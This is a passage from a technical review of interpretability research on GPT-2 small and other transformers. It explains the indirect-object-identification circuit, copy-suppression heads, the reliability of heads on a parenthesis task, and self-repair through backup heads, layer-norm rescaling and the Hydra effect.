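- "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" keeps the position of the repeated name but makes the token signal irrelevant.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal, which now leads away from "Mary" in the original sentence.
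- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both signals.

By combining the alterations they obtained every pairing of signals. The table gives the logit difference after each patch.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With the token signal inverted, the model still favours "Mary" by 1.77. With the position signal inverted, it favours "John" even though the token signal is correct. The two effects approximately add up:

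logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The average error of this formula is about 7% of the normal logit difference. The position signal is therefore more than twice as strong as the token signal, and between them they account for the whole of the name movers' preference for the right name.

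Finding the token and position signals has since become a standard test for other interpretability methods. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark, scores methods partly on how well they locate these two signals in GPT-2 small.

### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so earlier components must have written that position into the residual stream at the second "John". Wang and colleagues therefore patched paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found four heads with a significant effect.

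Two of them, L0H1 and L3H0, attend from the second "John" back to the first. Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads and proposed that they copy the position of the earlier occurrence to the later one. The other two, the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John". The previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 supply the induction heads' keys at "went".

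Three more heads help differently, by changing the S-inhibition heads' keys at the second "John". L0H10 attends to the first "John" but also somewhat to the words between the two. L5H8 and L5H9 attend to the token after the first "John", with less focus than the other induction heads. Wang and colleagues called each of the three a "fuzzy" member of its group and suggested that they amplify the position signal.

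Wang and colleagues also tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. They patched in these heads' outputs from sentences in which the repeated name was in the other position. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the fall was less than 8% as large. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore supply nearly all of the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads probably get the token signal directly from the second "John", since they attend to it and its stream contains the name.

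*InversionView* (2024) supports this result for L5H5 with a different method, in which a separately trained model generates sentences on which a chosen head has nearly the same output as it has on the original. Here the original sentence introduced Bradley and then Rebecca, and L5H5's output was taken at the second "Bradley". The names in the generated sentences varied freely, with pairs such as Kelly and Aaron or Kyle and Paul, but the output always came from a token that repeated the first of the two names. In one sentence that token came at the very end instead of just after the opening clause, so the output seems not to depend on the exact distance between the two occurrences.

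### What the position signal marks

The form of the position signal was still unknown in 2022. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John". They had ruled out absolute position, because adding words to the start of the sentence barely changed the logit difference (from 3.56 to 3.57). They listed the signal's form among the most interesting questions for further work.

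*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggested instead that the position signal records which side of "and" the repeated name was on. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. People can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. In layer 5, which contains L5H5, three features mattered noticeably for the IOI task. All three were active on repeated words that had earlier appeared next to "and", either before or after it.

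The hypothesis could then be tested without the autoencoder, by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". In one experiment, the patched outputs came from prompts with three changes: different names, extra text before the sentence, and extra text between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The side of "and" stayed the same, and 93% of the logit difference survived. In the other experiment the only change was from "and" to "alongside", and just 43% survived. (Both percentages are relative to setting the same outputs to zero.)

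The result rules out distance as the main signal, since the extra text changed the distance and did little harm. It doesn't show that "and" is the whole signal, because 43% is well above zero. The patches also covered only layers 5 and 6, where the induction heads are. The duplicate-token heads, in layers 0 and 3, may encode position differently.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) independently reached a similar account, which helps to explain why induction heads take part even though their usual prediction, that "went" will follow "John" again, is no use here. In the version with John first, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", an induction head at the second "John" attends to the token after the first one, which is "and", and copies information about it. The stream at the second "John" now records that "and"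 followed this name earlier. Later heads use this record as a clue about sentence structure and look for a name that came after "and", which is "Mary".

When Mary comes first, the token after the first "John" is "went", so there is no "and" to copy. One of the layer 5 features is for repeated words that earlier followed "and". That feature would cover this case, but it is less clear how the heads compute it.

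### The sentence from start to finish

The groups act in the following order on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

1. At "went", the previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 attend one token back and record that the token before "went" was "John".
2. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 attend to the first "John" and write information about its position.
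3. Also at the second "John", the induction heads L5H5, L5H8, L5H9 and L6H9 look for a position preceded by "John". They find "went", attend to it and add to the same position signal.
4. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 attend to the second "John". They copy the position signal and the name "John" into the stream at "to".
5. Also at "to", the name movers L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 build their queries from this stream. Two names are available, but the queries now match poorly with the first "John", so most of the attention goes to "Mary".
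6. The name movers copy "Mary", which raises its logit. The negative name movers take back part of the increase.

Information about the first "John" moves twice before the model uses it, first from around that word to the second "John", and then to the word "to". The model arrives at "Mary" by excluding "John", and none of these steps identifies "Mary" as the person who receives the drink.

The steps involve 16 heads. Two negative name movers and eight backup name movers bring the total to 26. The abstract of the version of *Interpretability in the Wild* published at the ICLR conference in 2023 gives a total of 28, also in seven groups. Membership depends partly on a cut-off. For instance, Wang and colleagues included a head as a backup if its effect passed a threshold of 2%, which they described as arbitrary. By their count, the 26 heads, each at the position where it acts, make up 1.1%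 of all head-position combinations in the model and reproduce 87% of its logit difference.

### What the 2022 study left open

The circuit's largest omission is the contribution of the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left them running in all their experiments on heads, because only heads can move information between positions. They then removed the MLPs one at a time, which had little effect except for the first, whose removal reversed the sign of the logit difference. But when they kept the first and removed all the others together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". The later MLPs evidently do something that the task needs, though no single one of them is essential.

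Wang and colleagues also could not fully explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The three fuzzy heads affect this attention through the keys, but they explain only part of it. No head had a significant direct effect on it through the queries at "to".

Franco and Crovella found some further candidates with a method that needs one run of the model and no reference prompts. A head's QK matrix in GPT-2 small can be split into 64 comparisons, each between one direction in the stream at the reading position and one direction at the position the head might attend to. The head's attention score is the sum of the 64 results. On IOI prompts, 20 or fewer comparisons usually produced nearly all of a high score, and often only two or three did. Franco and Crovella kept those and discarded the rest as noise. They then looked for the earlier heads that had written in the corresponding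 directions, and repeated the process from each one.

Tracing back from the name movers identified L8H6 as a prominent source, as expected from the 2022 study. It also identified L2H8, which is not in the 2022 circuit. L2H8 attends to the verb of giving and feeds both L4H11 and L8H6. This suggests that the verb helps determine what the S-inhibition heads do, although the trace doesn't show how.

The comparisons also fill in some of the checks that Wang and colleagues omitted for lack of time, including whether the QK circuit of a duplicate-token head detects identical tokens. In L3H0, attention depends on many of the 64 comparisons, as one would expect of a head that matches whole tokens. L4H11 relies mainly on one, which is enough to identify an adjacent position. Wang and colleagues had also wanted to examine whether the duplicate-token heads' OV circuits copy position information. Franco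 and Crovella did not test this, since they studied only the QK side.

Both the trace and the weights suggest that it is uncertain which heads belong to the circuit. When Franco and Crovella kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in their trace were also in the 2022 circuit (precision), and the trace included 69% of the circuit heads they compared it with (recall). *Talking Heads* (2024) searched the weights for heads that can strongly influence the query of the name mover L9H9. The strongest match was L8H3, which is not in the 2022 circuit, and three heads in layer 6 also stood out. Weights alone show only that a connection is possible. But the 2022 study averaged over prompts and looked for large drops in one number, so it could have missed heads whose effects are small or that other heads can replace.

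### Checking the connections without interventions

Almost all the evidence for the circuit's connections came from path patching with the same reference prompts. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested the connections without changing anything in the model. Their method runs a prompt once and treats the attention weights and MLP activations from that run as fixed. It then divides the final logit among the components that produced it, and each component's share among the earlier components that fed it.

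For attention, this works because the residual stream is a sum. Write c_i for what an earlier component c wrote at position i. Apart from layer normalisation, whose scale the method holds constant, a head's score for attending from i to j splits into one term per earlier component:

q_i · k_j = Σ_c (W_Q c_i) · (W_K x_j)

Each term is the contribution that c makes through the query. Splitting x_j in the same way gives contributions through the key, and a similar sum gives those through the value. The method follows and labels all three routes at every head. If the 2022 account is right, the expected group should rank near the top on the expected route, but not necessarily on the others.

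For 100 IOI prompts, Chen and colleagues started from each name mover, S-inhibition head and induction head in turn and ranked the earlier heads by their contribution. The table shows the median rank of the best-placed head in the expected group, and how often any head from that group appeared in the ranking.

| Connection | Route | Median rank without layer 0 | Appeared | Median rank with layer 0 |
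|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition → name mover | Query | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| Duplicate-token → S-inhibition | Value | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Induction → S-inhibition | Value | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Previous-token → induction | Key | 3 | 98% | 7 |

The connections also differ between the name movers' queries and keys, as Wang and colleagues had claimed. S-inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the queries but only tenth among the inputs to the keys, where they appeared less than half the time.

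The ranking omits layer 0, whose heads contribute a great deal whether or not a name repeats. Chen and colleagues showed this by running the reference prompts with three different names. L3H0's share of the input to the S-inhibition heads fell by 95% and L5H5's fell by 92%, so their contributions depend on the repeat. L0H1's share rose by 35% and L0H10's fell by only 25%, although both are supposed to be duplicate-token heads. Without layer 0, L3H0 is the only duplicate-token head left in the ranking. The test therefore gives good evidence for L3H0's role, but the evidence for L0H1 and L0H10 still comes from path patching and attention patterns.

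A large contribution also doesn't prove that a component is necessary, because the model might produce the same answer without it. The test complements path patching with evidence from the unmodified run, where no head can be compensating for an intervention.

Chen and colleagues also traced the logits back to the input tokens. On the reference prompts, the third name supplied 23.9% of the positive contributions towards predicting itself. This fell to 7.3% when the third name was a repeat, slightly less than the 8.7% that the third name contributed towards predicting an unrelated name. The repetition had therefore cancelled the name's usual tendency to be copied. This agrees with the S-inhibition account, though there is no known correct value to compare the figures with.

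### What the task itself requires

These checks concern how GPT-2 small solves the task, and a much simpler model could solve it too. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small transformers from scratch on a symbolic version. Each sequence consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker where the model has to answer. The correct answer is the name that appears only once, so for "John Mary John" it is "Mary". With six names there are 60 possible sequences. The models had no MLPs and no layer normalisation, and their residual stream was eight numbers long.

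With no attention layer, a model could only give each of the six names a probability of about 17%. With one attention head, it narrowed the choice to the two names in the sequence, giving each about 50%. Two heads in a single layer, with the same total number of parameters, solved the task perfectly.

Adhikari found that the two heads contribute differently, and calls them additive and contrastive. The additive head attends to the first two names and raises the scores of both. The contrastive head's output lies closest to the difference between the two names, so it raises the score of the right name and lowers that of the repeated one. Adhikari notes that the separation is imperfect, since the contrastive head also raises the right name's score on its own.

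A simplified calculation shows why two heads can be enough. Suppose the additive head adds 1 to the logit of each of the first two names, and the contrastive head subtracts 1 from the logit of the third. For "John Mary John", this gives

- Mary: 1
- John: 1 − 1 = 0
- any other name: 0

and "Mary" wins. The two heads need not exchange any information, because the subtraction takes place in the residual stream.

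A single head cannot both raise the correct name's logit and lower the repeated name's by attending to the names, because its attention weights are never negative and its OV circuit has the same effect on a name's logit wherever the name appears. If the head raises the logits of the names it attends to, it cannot also lower the repeated name's. If it lowers them, a name that isn't in the sequence will end up with a higher logit than both.

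The contrastive head cannot be comparing the names and picking one, although Adhikari describes it as attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. In a one-layer model, the query at the answer marker contains nothing about the third name, so for any given pair of first two names, the ratio between their attention weights must be the same whichever of them is repeated. The third name can change only how much attention is left for the pair as a whole. The pattern in Adhikari's plots is an average over many pairs of names.

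Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%. Removing it from the values cut accuracy by 93%, and removing it from the keys cut accuracy by 27%. The centre of GPT-2 small's circuit also depends on queries and values, because the S-inhibition heads receive the position signal in their values and pass it to the name movers' queries. Models with more than one layer may therefore tend to learn this kind of arrangement even when they could do the task without it, although one tiny model is weak evidence.

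The task itself, then, only requires a model to make the names it has seen more likely and the repeated one less likely. It can do this without previous-token heads, induction heads, a position signal or MLPs. However, the symbolic version leaves out much of what makes the English sentences hard. Its repeated name is always in third place, so a head can find it by position alone. In English, the repeat can come after any number of other words, and the model first has to detect it. Without position information, a two-head model reached only about 70% accuracy. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model could handle new ones. Adhikari leaves open how complicated the sequences can get before two heads are no longer enough.

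Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than necessary because those models learn many tasks at once. Adhikari's experiment doesn't test this, since each small model learned only one task, but GPT-2 small provides some support for it. Its previous-token and induction heads do the same jobs on random tokens, where there are no givers or receivers. On repeated random sequences, most of the name movers and their backups also raise the logit of the correct next token. In Wang's 2026 map, which groups heads by their weights alone, two of the three name movers are in the same group of 30 heads as all five induction heads. The heads that find the right name in GPT-2 small seem to be largely ones that also help continue repeated text.

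## Heads that push down words already in the text

On the IOI task, the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 lower the logit of the right answer, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* guessed that GPT-2 small has such heads because they might help it "hedge", since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) then studied L10H7 on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression*. They found that it mainly lowers the scores of words that the model is about to repeat, and that this improves the model's predictions on average.

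### Two kinds of suppression

Researchers use "suppression" for two effects. An S-inhibition head changes where a name mover head attends, whereas a negative head lowers a word's logit directly.

Suppose a name mover adds three times its attention to each name's logit. If it splits its attention evenly between "Mary" and "John", it adds 1.5 to both. An S-inhibition head might shift the attention to 0.8 and 0.2, so that the name mover adds 2.4 and 0.6, a difference of 1.8. With the even split, a negative head could produce the same difference by subtracting 1.8 from John's logit. If the name mover were removed, the S-inhibition head would have no effect on the logits, but a negative head with unchanged attention would still subtract 1.8.

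### How L10H7 lowers a copied word

McDougall and colleagues call L10H7's mechanism copy suppression. It has three steps, which they illustrate with the text "All's fair in love and".

1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which is already in the text.
2. L10H7's query at "and" reflects this prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
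3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The same steps explain why L10H7 hurts on the IOI task. Two of the three name movers are in layer 9, so the residual stream already favours "Mary" when L10H7 reads it. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with its value from prompts containing three unrelated names. L10H7 and L11H10 then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John". (Removing the name movers also leaves less to suppress, which makes copy suppression one cause of self-repair.)

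L10H7 behaves similarly on other tasks. On repeated random tokens, it counteracts the induction heads more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small does. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that on factual questions about a country, L10H7 and L11H10 mainly lower the probability of the country named in the prompt and do not seem to directly lower the probability of the answer.

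A copy-suppressing head can also help with the IOI task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found such heads in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both names already have high scores before these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that appears more often, which is the wrong answer. Whether a copy-suppressing head hurts performance on a task therefore depends on what the earlier layers have predicted.

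Heads that do not specialise in suppression can also contribute to it. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined models listing several answers to one question, such as cities in a country, which requires them to avoid repetition. Most heads contributed moderately both to promoting new answers and to suppressing earlier ones.

### Testing the account

McDougall and colleagues first tested L10H7's OV circuit by calculating what the head would write if it attended to only one token. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. On web text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token's logit was among the ten that fell most in 78.24% of cases.

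For the QK circuit, they built a query from the unembedding vector of one token, as if the model were predicting that token and nothing else. They then compared the query with a key for every token in the vocabulary. The predicted token's own key scored highest for 95.72% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so L10H7 might have been matching identical tokens. But when they built the query from the token's representation as an input, the match was much weaker. The head therefore responds to the token the model predicts next, whatever the current token is.

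These tests use idealised inputs. To find out how much of the head's behaviour on web text they explain, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else that L10H7 does. They kept its output from an earlier token only if that token was among the 5% in the text that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. They then calculated

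effect preserved = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

where D is the average KL divergence from the normal model's predictions, and "head removed" means replacing the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average. A value of 1 would mean that copy suppression reproduces the head's direct effect perfectly.

| Restriction on L10H7 | Effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Output: only lowers the attended token's own logit | 81.1% |
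| Attention: only to strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The figure of 76.9% depends on the measure. McDougall and colleagues found that the restricted head preserved 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when they measured the size of the change in loss on each token, ignoring its direction. One reason is that KL divergence gives little weight to low-probability tokens, but a change in such a token's probability has a large effect on the loss if that token comes next.

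The restrictions are also fairly permissive. Many other heads in layers 9 to 11 kept more than half of their effect under them, though none kept as much as L10H7. The result is good evidence that copy suppression is L10H7's main function, but the 76.9% figure makes the test look more distinctive than it is.

### What the test leaves out

Most of the loss comes from the restriction on the output, which alone causes a loss of 18.9 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the restriction on attention. Part of the missing output probably lowers related words. In 42% of the cases that McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head lowered most, but was not first. In 90% of those cases, the most lowered token was a variant of the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The ablation discards this effect because it keeps only the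 change to the attended token's own logit.

The head's attention is also less well understood than readers might infer from the 95.2% figure. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues calculated the attention to each word using only the part of the query that points along that word's unembedding vector. This preserved 25% of the head's effect. Adding related word forms and fitting two correction factors for every token raised the figure to 61%. Something else in the query evidently helps L10H7 find the word, but they could not identify what it represents. It doesn't seem to do a separate job, because it mattered most on the same prompts where the word's own direction mattered most.

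Some words largely escape suppression. The tokens that fail the OV test are often function words such as "of", "that" and "their".

### Why training produces negative heads

The explanation closest to the original "hedge" is that negative heads stop the model from being overconfident. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If the model raises the probability of its top token from 95% to 99%, the loss falls by 0.04 when that token is right. If another token is right and has all the remaining probability, the loss rises by 1.61, about 39 times as much. A head that lowers the top token's probability could therefore reduce the average loss even though that token is often right.

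L10H7's effects fit this account. McDougall and colleagues found that the head spreads probability over more tokens and reduces overconfidence, while most other heads do the opposite. (They also write that removing its direct effect makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this result.) But any head that lowers leading candidates will tend to spread out the probabilities, regardless of why it formed.

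In one toy model, a suppressing head made the model more confident. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads to sort lists of numbers. When the numbers were close together, one head learned to copy the numbers it attended to and the other learned to suppress them. Replacing the second head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged but slightly increased the loss and made the model less confident. The comparison with L10H7 is loose, because both heads are in the same layer and the suppressing head can't use the copying head's output.

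Another explanation is that negative heads correct naive copying. Once a word such as "prison" has appeared in a text, it is more likely to appear again, so heads that copy earlier words are useful overall. But they also predict repeats in the wrong places, and a later head could learn to remove those predictions. Function words are common whether or not they have appeared before, so copying them does little to improve predictions. This may be why L10H7 mostly does not suppress them.

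If this is right, copying should develop first. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and copy-suppressing heads appear in Pythia at around the same stage, after roughly 2 to 8 billion training tokens. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examined this period more closely in three Pythia models and found an early phase in which the models preferred the repeated name on the IOI task. At the worst checkpoint, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name over the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, although its general predictions were still improving.

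Dahiya and Blondin traced part of this error to a set of heads that raise the repeated name's logit. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeat improved the logit difference in all three models. Changing the name that the heads read at its first mention made the output follow the new name, so the heads were copying. Dahiya and Blondin then measured, at earlier checkpoints, the head that most effectively lowers the repeated name's logit at the end of training, L8H9 in the smallest model.

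| Checkpoint of Pythia 160M | L8H9's attention to the second mention | Direct contribution to that name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst point (step 2,000) | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 1,000 steps later | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| End of training (step 143,000) | 0.934 | −6.22 |

Putting L8H9's final weights into the model from step 2,000 raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85, 35% of the way to its final value. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model. L8H9 attends from the end of the prompt to the second mention, as S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small, so some of the gain may come from changing where later heads attend.

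The order in which copying and suppression develop fits the copying explanation but doesn't prove that copying causes suppression to develop. As Dahiya and Blondin point out, the training data might determine the order of the two. Testing this would require changing the training.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, made a related change when training a model with 1 billion parameters. They excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the text, which was 31.7% of tokens. At the remaining positions, repeating what had followed the current token before was always wrong. Of the ten heads that attended most like induction heads, six lowered the logit of the token that an induction head would copy, compared with two of ten in a model trained normally. Training that penalises copying can therefore produce heads that find a repeated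 pattern and oppose it. Normal training often rewards copying, though, so the experiment doesn't show that L10H7 formed this way.

Using one matrix to embed and unembed tokens tends to make a model predict the current token again. McDougall and colleagues also considered whether negative heads might cancel this tendency. That can't be the general explanation, because Pythia uses separate matrices and still has copy-suppressing heads, although the researchers found weaker suppression there than in GPT-2.

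The explanation that these heads correct naive copying currently has the best support, because researchers have observed this correction during training. It is also compatible with the idea that the heads improve calibration, since strongly predicting a wrong copy is an overconfident mistake.

### Heads that raise the wrong token

L10H7 makes predictions worse on almost as many tokens of web text as it makes them better, yet it reduces the loss on average. Other heads do harm because the rule they follow is unreliable. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied this in seven models released between 2019 and 2023, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to close the parentheses in a line of code such as "print(str(str(245", which should continue with ")))". The correct answer is always one token, because each model has separate tokens for one,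 two, three and four closing parentheses. All seven models were at least 99% accurate with one or two parentheses, but many failed with more.

| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues projected each head's output onto the four possible tokens and checked whether the right one scored highest. Most of the heads that reached 70% accuracy did so for only one number of parentheses. But L30H0 in CodeLlama was almost always right for all four, making it more accurate than the full model, which averaged 96%. GPT-2 XL also had a head that was reliable for one, two and three parentheses, although the full model always failed with three.

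Many heads raised several of the closing tokens at once, including wrong ones. Rai and colleagues concluded that the models contain reliable mechanisms but that unreliable ones outweigh them. To test this, they ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to 100% on the version with three parentheses, and strengthening ten raised it to about 100% on the version with four. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every version, except GPT-2 small on the version with four parentheses.

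These models therefore already had the information needed for the right answer. However, Rai and colleagues strengthened the reliable heads without removing the unreliable ones, so the experiment does not identify which components had outweighed the reliable heads. They also caution that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the benefit, and that adding up separate contributions can miss mechanisms that suppress noise.

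Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general programming ability. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, CodeLlama's score fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, Pythia's rose from 10.4% to 11.0%, and Llama 2's rose from 11.6% to 17.1%.

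## Heads that take over when others are removed

In GPT-2 small, the name movers L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 copy the right name to the output on the IOI task. When Wang and colleagues replaced all three heads' outputs with averages from the reference prompts, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other components made up for most of the loss. This is called self-repair, and it means that removing a head can have little effect even if the head contributes a great deal in the normal model.

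### The eight backup name movers

Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching with the name movers removed, to find the heads that now affected the logits directly. Leaving aside heads that already belonged to another group, they kept eight and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, these heads had behaved in several ways:

- L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 already behaved much like name movers.
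- L10H2 and L11H9 attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copied both.
- L11H2 attended more to the first "John" and mostly copied that.
- L9H7 attended to the second "John". (The main text of *Interpretability in the Wild* describes it as copying this name, but the appendix has it writing negatively.)

L9H0 and L9H7 can't be responding to the removal, because they are in the same layer as the earliest name movers and so receive no name mover's output. They were presumably listed because their normal contribution was already above the cut-off.

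The other six can react to what the name movers do. McDougall and colleagues found from the weights that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. Without the name movers, they attend to the name more and copy it more. It is still unclear which part of the name movers' output they respond to. Most backup heads hardly changed when the researchers removed the part that directly raises the logit of "Mary", so the relevant signal must be elsewhere in that output.

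The name "backup" may also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed these heads copying names in more general text when no heads had been removed. They also began copying names on the IOI task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They seem to be ordinary name-copying heads that are mostly inactive on this task because earlier heads have already copied the name.

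### Negative heads with less to suppress

Removing the name movers leaves the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 with less to suppress, so they lower the logit of "Mary" by less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference rose after the removal, as a share of the total rise. The two negative heads accounted for 39%.

The same mechanism can hide the importance of a negative head. If L10H7 is removed, the word it would have suppressed is still strongly predicted when L11H10 reads the residual stream, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

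### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Self-repair can occur even if no later head or MLP changes its output. The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head with a large direct contribution often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. S then falls to S′, and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derived the change in the right token's logit:

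change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Without the rescaling, the logit would have fallen by 0.5, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the drop.

They measured this ratio for L11H2 in Pythia 160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest. It was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across several models, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they describe this figure as only a rough guide.

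In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that rescaling explained much less of the compensation in four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at most 4.5%. Differences in method could account for this. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in values from a matched prompt, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream. They also measured the difference between two answers' logits, and a 2% rescaling adds little to a small difference.

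### Later MLPs and the Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They compared the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token with how far that logit fell when they removed the layer.

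For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In the examples they show, removing one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

Late MLPs also contributed to the repair. They normally lower the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. In Rushing and Nanda's simplified version, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

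At middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the compensation grew with depth, reaching almost all of it at layer 23 of 32. At that layer, the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the amount of compensation.

Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was much less regular than these averages suggest. For the same head, later components could restore almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. A few neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of that layer's repair. In Llama 7B, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of L30H8's direct contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons helped on different text. When they removed one head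 in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

Self-repair isn't universal, however. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit for the concept of animacy from four models and searched the rest of each model for a replacement. It found no compact backup circuit, but the search could have missed one spread over many connections.

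### Does dropout cause self-repair?

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero during training, so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was why GPT-2 small had backup heads.

Dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model, and Rushing and Nanda found it in Pythia models, all of which were trained without dropout.

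*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports a related but opposite effect. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and the researchers suggest that dropout in those architectures may explain the difference.

Dropout may still have had an effect in GPT-2 small. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without it.

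McGrath and colleagues also suggest, as a conjecture, that training occasionally breaks components and so favours models that can work without them. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be a by-product of how models build predictions. If each layer acts to reduce the error left by earlier layers, a later head will compensate for a missing earlier one without a separate mechanism for handling damage.

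### A switch or a constant opposition

The word "backup" suggests a head that switches on when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components respond all the time, and that ablation merely makes this visible. They tested the idea by weakening a signal in stages. In GPT-2 small, they used pairs of IOI prompts with the two names exchanged, and set the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 to values between those on the two prompts. At a dose λ of 1 the heads have their normal output, at 0 their output favours neither name, and at −1 it is the output from the other prompt. If a later head works like a switch, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues predicted a straight line instead:

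contribution = a + γλ

Here a is the head's contribution when the dose is 0. A negative γ means the later head contributes more as the name movers contribute less.

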